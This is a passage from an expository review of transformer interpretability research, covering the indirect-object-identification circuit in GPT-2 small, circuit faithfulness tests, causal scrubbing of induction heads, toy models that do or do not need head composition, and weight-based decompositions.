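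Wang and colleagues next investigated why the Name Movers attend to "Mary". They set aside the values, since these heads seemed to copy whatever they attend to, and the keys, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its position probably holds little information about the task. So they patched into the queries at "to" and identified four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, called S-Inhibition Heads. Patching all four at once shifted the Name Movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The link from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers is therefore Q-composition.

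The S-Inhibition Heads attend from "to" mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Their signal steers attention away from the first "John", which they don't attend to directly, so some earlier head must already have brought information about it to the second "John". Path patching confirmed this and showed that the information enters mostly through the S-Inhibition Heads' values. Four heads are responsible. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads do.

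Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affect the S-Inhibition Heads through their keys. Their attention patterns are less clear. Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads, and suggest that they strengthen the same signal by drawing more attention to it. No head had a significant direct effect on the S-Inhibition Heads' queries.

An induction head can attend to "went" if its key there contains the preceding "John". The researchers patched into the induction heads' keys at "went" and identified two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Induction heads can also work by Q-composition, so the researchers patched into the queries at the second "John" too, but found no significant effect. The experiment shows that these heads use K-composition rather than Q-composition on these sentences, although either would give the same output.

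| Heads that write | Heads that read | Form | Position of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | Induction: 5.5, 6.9 | K | "went" |
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0 | S-Inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | V | second "John" |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9 | S-Inhibition | V | second "John" |
| Fuzzy: 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | S-Inhibition | K | second "John" |
| S-Inhibition | Name Movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Q | "to" |

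The two Negative Name Movers and eight backup heads bring the total to 26 heads. All three forms of composition occur in this circuit. V-composition hardly mattered in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, but it is a central step here because it lets a head at "to" use information about a position it doesn't attend to.

Weight measurements by Merullo and colleagues and by Wang agree with several of these links. Only Wang searched for links independently, because Merullo and colleagues used the path-patching results to choose which pairs to measure.

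### The position of a name

The S-Inhibition Heads could tell the Name Movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is now where "Mary" was. The heads' output on this sentence has the original token signal and an inverted position signal. If the researchers instead kept the pattern of the original and inserted random names, only the position signal was still correct. Combining such changes gave six conditions, with these logit differences:

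| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while inverting the token signal alone only halves its preference for "Mary". The six results fit a simple sum fairly well,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

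where each signal is 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and the token signal is 0 for a random name. The average error is 7% of the baseline. The position seems to be relative, since the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, when the signal came from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns".

The researchers then made the same kind of replacement one step earlier, in the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position signal there caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference seen when altering it in the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its positions caused less than 8% of that drop. So these V links carry almost only position information. The S-Inhibition Heads presumably get the token signal by attending directly to the second "John".

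An induction head's contribution to the model's behaviour depends on which later heads read its output. On random sequences that repeat, heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise its logit, as the standard description requires. In an IOI sentence, that token is "went", which is not the answer, and the S-Inhibition Heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". The induction heads have the same weights and attend in the same way in both cases. The duplicate-token heads attend to a different position but supply the same kind of signal as the induction heads do in the IOI sentence.

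How the induction heads encode the position remains unclear. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate this, and they didn't check the weights to see whether the duplicate-token heads copy position vectors. They considered identifying the two signals more precisely to be one of the most interesting open questions.

### Direct paths through MLP layers

Wang and colleagues call an effect direct when it doesn't pass through another head. In the third run of path patching, they hold the heads fixed but recompute the MLP layers and the normalization, so the sender's altered output can reach the receiver through any MLP layer in between. GPT-2 small has an MLP layer after every attention layer, so at least one lies between any two heads in different layers, and seven lie between duplicate-token head 0.1 and the S-Inhibition Heads in layer 7.

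An arrow from one head to another in the IOI circuit may mean that the second head reads the first head's output directly from the residual stream, that several MLP layers transform that output first, or both. The experiments don't distinguish these cases. Composition scores measure only the part of the connection that bypasses the MLP layers, so the scores and the interventions can disagree about a connection without either being wrong.

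The task depends on the MLP layers. Removing the first one makes the average logit difference negative, as does removing all the later ones together. When Variengien, one of the IOI researchers, later tested the circuit by another method, he allowed every MLP layer on every path because the original researchers had made no claims about them. Some of the connections between heads therefore contain unexplained steps.

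### How complete is the circuit?

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to knock out everything outside it except the MLP layers. The circuit includes its 26 heads only at the positions where it uses them, or 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. The isolated circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. They call this closeness to the full model "faithfulness".

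A circuit can be faithful and still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. A further test, completeness, detects such omissions by removing the same heads from both the proposed circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still perform alike. If the proposed circuit includes only one of the twins, removing that twin leaves it with no heads, while the full model can still use the other.

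The IOI circuit passed this test when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes such as the Name Movers. They then built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to widen the gap between circuit and model, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes (one contained 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2), and the researchers could not interpret them. Something outside the circuit's 26 heads must matter in those cases, but the test doesn't identify it or show how it connects to the rest.

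Faithfulness also did not distinguish good circuits from worse ones. A smaller circuit without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the 26-head circuit. It scored much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

A third criterion, minimality, requires that every head in the circuit affect performance once some other set of heads is removed. All 26 passed, though a few contributed little more than 1% of the original logit difference. The intact circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10. Within the isolated circuit, knocking out both previous-token heads reduced this to 1.31, knocking out all four induction heads, including the fuzzy ones, reduced it to 0.97, and knocking out all three duplicate-token heads reduced it to 0.60. The losses from the induction heads and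 the duplicate-token heads add up to more than the intact circuit's total, so by Wimsatt's standard the two groups are not parts of an aggregate. Knocking out the four S-Inhibition Heads, which read from both groups, left only 0.24.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, a sentence in which both names repeat should cause errors. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the last clause, so that both names appeared twice before the model's answer. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model favored the wrong name, "John", in 23% of cases. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the model made this error in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the failures. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these examples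 without the circuit. They also observed that the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary" as well in these examples, which the circuit diagram doesn't cover.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest positive direct effects on the answer. Other heads had compensated for the loss. The researchers ran path patching again with those three heads knocked out and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects that didn't already belong to another class. They called these Backup Name Mover Heads.

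Of the eight heads, four behave much like ordinary Name Movers before the ablation, two attend equally to both names, one attends mainly to the first "John", and one attends mainly to the second. Both Negative Name Movers opposed the answer less after the ablation, and head 10.7 began to support it. Wang and colleagues suspected that these changes came from training with dropout, which disables random parts of a network at each step and might therefore encourage redundancy, but they did not test this.

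The name "backup" suggests that these heads wait until something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. Ablation compares only two states of a model, so it can't distinguish a head that starts working after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal gradually, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (inverted), and measured each later component's contribution to the answer. Their model of the response is a straight line,

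$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

For instance, a head with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.3$ contributes 0.2 when the signal is normal and 0.5 when the signal is gone. Its contribution rises because its response to the normal signal had been reducing it by 0.3. An observer who saw only those two states might wrongly conclude that the head had begun compensating for the missing signal.

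In the IOI circuit, Ahmad and colleagues varied the output of Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the responses of ten later heads. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Negative Name Mover 11.10 responded nonlinearly, but its response became nearly linear when they also controlled 10.7, the other Negative Name Mover. So 11.10 seems to depend on the Name Movers largely through 10.7.

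Across the ten heads, the size of the slope also had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the weight-based Q-composition score from the two Name Movers, but slightly negative correlations with the scores for keys and values. On this account, backup is the effect of ordinary Q links that are active in every run, whether or not the model is damaged. This would make it somewhat easier to decide whether backup heads belong to the circuit.

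The evidence is still limited because it comes from only ten heads in one model, and the result is sensitive to details of the fit. When the researchers left out the normal signal strength, two of the later heads no longer passed their test, and one head that the Name Movers cannot influence passed.

### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

Path patching tests connections one at a time, so it can miss cases where several small connections matter together. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a way to test a whole set of claims about connections at once. A hypothesis about a network implies that certain activations can be replaced with activations from other inputs without affecting the behaviour. The researchers make every replacement the hypothesis allows and check whether the behaviour persists.

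A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies this to a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Second-layer heads 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads, and 0.0 was the previous-token head. The researchers measured the model's prediction error, or loss, only after tokens where repetition usually helps predict the next token. Running both induction heads on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by the percentage of this 0.053 increase it removed, so a loss of 0.160 scores 100% and a loss of 0.213 scores 0%.

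The researchers began with the textbook account, in which an induction head takes its values and queries from the token embeddings alone, and its keys only from what the previous-token head brings from one position back. They replaced everything else that these inputs normally include with content from an unrelated text, then relaxed the account step by step.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
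|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their usual attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. The previous-token head and three other heads run without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As in 2, but for the queries the three other heads always attend to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
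| 5. As in 4, with some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The textbook account includes a real connection, since the keys keep 79% with only the previous-token head. But the whole account restores only about a third of the loss. Its largest omission is in the queries, which it derives from the embedding alone.

Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 supply much of what is missing there. They attend to the current token and to earlier copies of it, such as every earlier "Democratic" when the current word is "Democratic". All those copies have the same content in the first layer, so the fourth hypothesis restricts these heads' attention to the current position, and the queries still recover 97%. This is Q-composition by definition, because a later head's queries contain earlier heads' outputs. Yet these heads bring in almost no new information from elsewhere in the text. They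 mainly change how the model represents the current token, much as an MLP layer would. An arrow labelled Q in a diagram would not distinguish this from moving information between positions.

The second hypothesis extended queries and keys to the last three tokens, which raised the combined score from 62% to 76%. This increase supports the earlier suggestion that induction heads can match more than one token.

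The fifth hypothesis makes exceptions for where the previous-token head attends. In "I've", the apostrophe takes up two tokens, and the head attends from "ve" past both of them to "I". It also behaves differently after "a" and "an" and at full stops. Treating these cases separately improved the keys from 91% to 94%. The head's attention pattern is therefore part of the circuit's organization, even when the head seems to simply attend one token back.

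In each of the six tests, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36%, and the measured score is 35%. We'd expect this if the head's usefulness depended jointly on its queries, keys and values, so that damage to one input reduced the benefit of the other two. However, the scores aren't true proportions and can fall below zero or exceed 100%.

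The third hypothesis scored highest, but the researchers preferred the later ones, which are more specific. Any hypothesis that leaves every connection intact would recover 100%, so a score is informative only when considered with how much the hypothesis rules out.

### Later checks of the IOI circuit

The 87% for the IOI circuit comes from one test, which replaces the outputs of whole heads at chosen positions with averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable choices and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. Scores fell when they inserted outputs from another sentence instead of averages, and when they did not distinguish between token positions. Scores rose with the number of sentences in the average. Averaging each sentence's percentage also gave a higher score than taking the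 percentage of the averages.

Removing connections instead of heads was the change most relevant to composition. Wang and colleagues' test had left every connection among the chosen heads in place. Miller and colleagues removed all connections outside the published diagram and kept the specified token positions, which matches the original hypothesis most closely. The median score rose well above 100%. The diagram's connections are sufficient for the task, but alone they separate the two names more sharply than the full model does. The removed connections presumably include some that normally work against the correct answer.

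Other circuits can also give the correct answer a larger margin than the intact model does. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' three criteria to a different behaviour. In one test, the margin is 0.89 for its final set of 189 heads and 0.55 for the intact model.

Averages also hide large differences between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small well on average but not on many individual sentences, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit consistently matched the model better when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second.

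Miller and colleagues illustrate how ablation tests can disagree, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known algorithm. At each position, it computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its heads receives position information from the input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection appears necessary. Inserting the signal from another text leaves the information intact, because positions are the same in every text, so the connection appears irrelevant. Which result is correct depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task. In mechanist terms, the choice of ablation helps define the phenomenon and therefore which connections are relevant to it.

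The number of connections needed also depends on the accuracy required. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), automated searches on an ordinarily fine-tuned model reached 85% faithfulness on IOI with 1,000 connections, 90% with 4,000, and 95% with 16,000. A short diagram may capture most of a behaviour, but the rest can be spread over very many connections.

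*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tests instead whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. In 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 884 times. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of its errors. On the other 84.8% of errors, the circuit gave the right answer.

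The researchers then searched for omitted heads that could account for the errors. In a separate test set, adding 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.4 percentage points. Comparable random additions reached a median of 29.3% agreement on errors. The researchers traced how the extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed.

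Most of the 137 errors arose through a connection already in the diagram, from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers. When the researchers patched the altered part of the S-Inhibition signal from the extended circuit into the queries of the original circuit's Name Movers, including the negative and backup ones, the original circuit made 120 of the errors. Part of the alteration came from the object in the sentence. Replacing the information from a word like "bone" with that from "snack" restored the correct name in 107 cases, and 68 of these corrections disappeared when the researchers kept the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs unchanged. The diagram therefore included the right connection but lacked some of the inputs that determine the signal it carries.

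A second route was missing entirely. Five first-layer heads and later MLP layers change how the model represents "Mary" at the name's position, which alters the keys the Name Movers use to attend to it. Patching only those keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Wang and colleagues had excluded the Name Movers' keys from their search because they expected little information about the task so early in the sentence, so they could not have found this K link.

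## Small trained models: when composition is needed

Path patching shows that GPT-2 small uses certain connections for IOI, but not that the task requires them. A model trained on all kinds of text may use a longer circuit than necessary, or one of several circuits that would work equally well. To find out whether a behaviour needs composition, researchers train small models, for which they can choose the number of layers, the training data and which parts of the network to train.

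### The sudden appearance of induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 language models through training. The small ones had one to six layers with 12 heads each, and some also had MLP layers. The paper measured in-context learning, or how much a model's predictions improve as it sees more of a text, by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. It also tested every head on repeated random sequences and identified induction heads only by where they attend and what they copy, so a head can qualify regardless of how it gets the information it needs.

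In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training. In the small models, this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The gap in loss between early and late tokens in the text grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve has a bump there. The one-layer models never formed induction heads and developed little in-context learning.

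The change also brought the errors we'd expect from induction. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

These results fit the view that induction requires two heads in different layers. But Olsson and colleagues call the one-layer result weak evidence by itself, since one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways. A drop in the loss also isn't a reliable sign of the circuit. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) found a similar drop in one-layer transformers that never learned their task.

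### Smeared keys

In the standard circuit, the previous-token head gives B's position the information it shares with the second A, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that no head had to do this job. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ replaces its ordinary key $k^h_j$ at position $j$ with

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1} .$$

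The head learns the number $\alpha^h$ during training, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. At 1, the head works normally. At 0, every key comes entirely from the preceding token, except the first token's key, which stays the same. Queries and values don't change, so a head can find B by matching the token before it and still copy B.

Suppose a single head reads A B C A after a start token, and a full match between query and key again scores 5.

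| $\sigma(\alpha)$ | Attention to B | Attention to the two A's together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

With an even mixture, half of B's key comes from A, but each A also keeps half of its own key, so all three positions match equally well. The head performs induction properly only if training moves $\sigma(\alpha)$ close to 0.

With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. Heads in a one-layer model can't compose, so the one-layer result can't come from models learning to compose heads in general. Olsson and colleagues considered that rival explanation, in which induction heads are only one product of a broader change during this period.

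The experiment therefore confirms that induction doesn't need a second attention head, provided that something else puts each token's predecessor into the key. Smearing is arguably a previous-token head built into the architecture, since the model still has to shift the information before it can match it. But a diagram of links between heads would leave out this step, because a head no longer performs it.

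Later studies found the same thing with other designs. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let each head mix the previous token into its values as well as its keys. They proved that one layer with one such head can perform induction, using keys from the previous token and values from the current one. They then trained models on random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. A one-layer standard transformer struggled to learn this. A two-layer standard model and a one-layer model with shifting both learned it perfectly, but the model with shifting learned much faster and had half as many parameters. A four-layer standard model learned no faster than the two-layer one.

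Xu and colleagues also tried a task that doesn't involve induction, memorizing the third token that goes with each of about 200 pairs. Shifting made no difference on this task, which suggests that it provides something induction in particular needs, rather than making the model a better learner in general.

Okpekpe and Orvieto used a recall task in which the model sees pairs such as "A 6 I 9 C 7" and must then answer 7 when given C, with several such questions per sequence. One-layer transformers did no better than guessing, however wide they were, while two-layer transformers succeeded and further layers brought no improvement. Adding a simple convolution, which mixes neighbouring positions, let a single layer solve the task. Replacing attention with Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state from token to token, also worked with a single layer, provided that the researchers tuned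 the learning rate carefully. Mamba's training showed no clear sign of induction heads forming, so recall doesn't always require attention or composition between heads.

### How far the evidence reaches in large models

In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could test the role of induction heads directly by ablating them, which removed almost all in-context learning. Ablating most other heads seemed to increase it. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary language patterns and from repetition in the text. When an ablation damages the first kind of prediction, the second can make a larger difference. This raises the measure of in-context learning, which is based on how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones.

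"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" concludes that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models. For small models with MLP layers, it concludes from ablations that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but it treats the evidence that they account for most of it as only suggestive.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its larger models, which have 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and its smeared-key models have only one or two layers. In the larger models, induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but the close match in timing is less informative because each model has only 14 or 15 training snapshots, compared with 200 for each small one. In the largest model, the paper also identifies heads that copy random sequences and help translate between English, French and German. This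 is evidence that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but it is little evidence of what share of in-context learning they account for.

Olsson and colleagues consider the most compelling alternative to be that other composed heads form at the same time. Larger models have more heads and so more room for such circuits, which could together matter more than induction does. If so, composition would still be important in large models, but mostly through links outside the induction circuit.

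### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the circuit appears so suddenly. They trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences of two handwritten character images, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of the images. The model had to give the repeated image's label. They assigned labels at random in every sequence, so the model could succeed only by looking back at the earlier pairs. It first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

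To check whether the finished model relied on composition, Singh and colleagues removed the first-layer heads' direct contributions to the output but left the second layer's computation unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. The first-layer heads therefore matter almost entirely through what the second layer does with their output, although their direct contributions had helped early in training.

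The model had three previous-token heads, and each was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. Several second-layer heads also did the same job. Accuracy was about 98% whether the model kept only the strongest one, head 3, or only the others. Models trained with only one working second-layer head still learned the task, but more slowly. The task therefore required composition, but most of the particular links between heads were dispensable. The researchers also found some V-composition, which had been negligible in Elhage and colleagues' original two-layer model.

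Their main method, clamping, sets chosen activations to the values they should have, from the start of training, and lets the rest of the network learn. The idea comes from a simple model of learning in which three quantities have to multiply to the right result. In the simplest case, these are three numbers whose product should be 1, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

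$$(1-abc)\,bc .$$

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times faster. When all three have to be learned together, each changes slowly until the others have grown, so the loss plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly.

Singh and colleagues used a model with one working second-layer head to look for parts of the induction circuit that behave like $a$, $b$ and $c$.

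| Clamped from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention pattern of a previous-token head | Much the same |
| Whole output of the first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying by the induction head | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth decline |
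| First layer and matching | Smooth decline |

They conclude that three parts interact: the first layer carries each token forward, the induction head matches queries to keys, and the same head copies the label. Changing the data supported this, since adding more kinds of images slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching.

The second head must also learn to copy before its link to the first is of much use, so the sudden drop is not simply the moment when one head begins to read another. However, an induction head can learn from a clamped first layer, whose signal does not come from a trained head. As with smeared keys, the induction head needs the right input, but that input doesn't have to come from a particular source.

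In these experiments, the researchers changed one part of the network and watched the others develop, which gives stronger evidence about the causes of learning than comparing snapshots could. But the models were small, every sequence contained exactly two examples, and the networks learned only this task.

### IOI in one layer

Sanford and colleagues proved that a standard transformer needs at least two layers to perform induction, unless the single layer is very large. There is no such proof for IOI. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small passes information through several layers. However, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, by Rabin Adhikari, shows that a much simplified version of the task needs only one layer.

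Every sequence in this version has six tokens: a start token, two different names, one of those names again, a marker, and the name that didn't repeat. After "John Mary Mary" and the marker, the model should answer "John", and after "John Mary John" and the marker, it should answer "Mary". With six names, there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them. The models had no MLP layers or normalization, and their residual stream had eight dimensions.

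| Layers | Heads per layer | Dimensions per head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | About 50% probability on each name |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 100% accuracy |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | Similar to the one-layer, two-head model |

The single head attended about equally to the first two names and copied both, which left a tie. Adhikari concludes that one head can't both identify the right name and copy it. That is slightly stronger than the experiment supports, because training may have missed a one-head solution that exists.

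A solution with two heads, neither of which reads the other's output, is easy to construct by hand. One head attends equally to the first two names and copies them, and the other attends to the third name and subtracts it. For "John Mary Mary", the first head writes half of "John" plus half of "Mary", and the second subtracts "Mary". The result is half of "John" minus half of "Mary", so the model predicts "John".

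The trained two-head model follows a similar plan. Head 0 attends to the first two names, and its output points mostly in the direction *correct + incorrect*, where each word stands for the vector of that name. Head 1's output points mostly in the direction *correct − incorrect*. When the model adds them, the incorrect name cancels:

$$(\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}) + (\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}) = 2 \times \text{correct}.$$

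The match isn't exact, because head 1's output also has some component along the sum. The eigenvalues are consistent with the two heads having these different roles. Those of head 0's OV matrix are all positive, as we'd expect if it copies, while half of those of head 1's OV matrix are complex with negative real parts.

On average, head 1 gives half its attention to the third name and most of the rest to whichever of the first two names doesn't repeat. This is puzzling because a one-layer model can't identify the correct name and then direct the head's attention to it. Under softmax, the ratio of a head's attention at two positions depends only on the query and the keys at those positions. Here the query always comes from the marker, and the keys of the first two names can't contain information about the third. So if the sequence begins "John Mary", the ratio of attention between those two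 names is the same whichever name comes next.

The average pattern must therefore depend on the names involved. Suppose the head prefers "John" to "Mary", with an extra preference for the third position. It then attends to the "John" in "John Mary Mary", which is correct, and to the last "John" in "John Mary John", which is incorrect. Over all pairs of names, such preferences would produce the reported averages, even though the head never uses the repetition to choose between the first two names. That choice would come only from the two heads' combined output.

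GPT-2 small works differently at exactly this point, because a signal from its S-Inhibition Heads changes which name the Name Movers attend to.

### IOI in two layers

With a second layer, the toy model can also use this kind of signal. In Adhikari's two-layer model, the first-layer head's attention from the third name depends on which name has repeated, so the head can gather information at that position. The second-layer head's attention from the marker goes mainly to the third name.

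To test which connections the model needed, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93.33% for the values and 26.67% for the keys. With only 60 sequences, these drops mean 60, 56 and 16 new errors. The model depends heavily on Q- and V-composition, and less on K-composition.

Without Q-composition, the model seems to have got every sequence wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would have done much better, so the ablation did more than remove information. Part of the damage may come from subtracting the first layer's output, which gives the second head an input unlike any in training. The test is good evidence that the second head relies on these inputs, but the exact percentages aren't reliable measures of how much information each one carries.

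This model could have solved the task without composition. Its two heads could have written to separate four-dimensional parts of the stream and added their contributions, as in the one-layer model. Adhikari suggests that training finds a composed solution more easily than it finds two separate subspaces. That is plausible, but the study examined the models only after training, so it doesn't show how either solution developed.

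### One behaviour, several organizations

The one-layer and two-layer models give the same answers to the same 60 sequences, but only the two-layer model has links between heads. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether a model's heads are composed. We can't tell from induction either, because a model can perform it with K-composition, Q-composition (which Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of in GPT-2) or, with smeared keys, no link between heads.

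The existence of a one-layer solution counts against the claim that transformers in general produce a given behaviour through composition. A particular model can still depend on composition, as the two-layer IOI model does, since it fails when its Q link is missing.

Whether the one-layer model counts as organized depends on whether we're explaining its logits or its answer. Each logit is an aggregate, in Wimsatt's sense, of the two heads' contributions. But choosing the highest logit is not a sum, so the correct answer can depend on both heads even though there is no composition and neither head affects the other. In this model, neither head appears able to determine the answer alone.

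It is much less certain that GPT-2 small could do IOI as simply. Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complex than a task requires because those models have to learn many tasks at once. But GPT-2 small's version of IOI is also harder. In the toy task, the names always occupy the same three positions, so a head can learn to subtract whatever is in the third. Adding one word before the names would make the hand-built version subtract the wrong name. GPT-2 small, whose position signal seems to be relative, can handle openings of different lengths.

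Position also matters to the trained toy model, since accuracy was only about 70% when Adhikari trained the same one-layer, two-head architecture without position information. The model with positions got its perfect score on sequences it had seen throughout training, so the score isn't evidence that it could handle new names or arrangements. Adhikari leaves open how much the sequences could vary before the two-head circuit failed and a model needed several steps, as in GPT-2 small.

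## Other decompositions: whether heads are the right parts

All the experiments so far treated attention heads as the parts and studied how they connect. But if heads aren't a mechanism's working parts, the links between them don't describe how it is organized. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, described this possibility in connection with an earlier method for dividing up a network's weights. Its example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism responsible could be spread over many neurons in several layers, and need not match any neuron, layer or head.

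Heads could be the wrong parts because one head does several unrelated jobs, or because several heads share one job. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head with several jobs in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line length. It also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776, and between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" back to "interpret". An arrow from this head to a later one in a circuit diagram wouldn't show which of these jobs the later head depends on.

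The broadest evidence that heads share jobs comes from preliminary results by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each of the substitute's many features carries one kind of information and moves it using its own mixture of the real heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The unrestricted version can do everything the restricted one can, so some advantage was inevitable, but this one is large. The features for induction, however, relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads.

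### Dividing the weights instead of the heads

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, at the interpretability company Goodfire, look for parts without assuming that they follow the boundaries between heads. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

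where piece $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but VPD can use more pieces than the matrix has dimensions, and it chooses them by their effect on the model's output.

The network shouldn't need every piece for every text. For each token position, a second network predicts an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every piece. The researchers then run the original model with altered matrices,

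$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1 .$$

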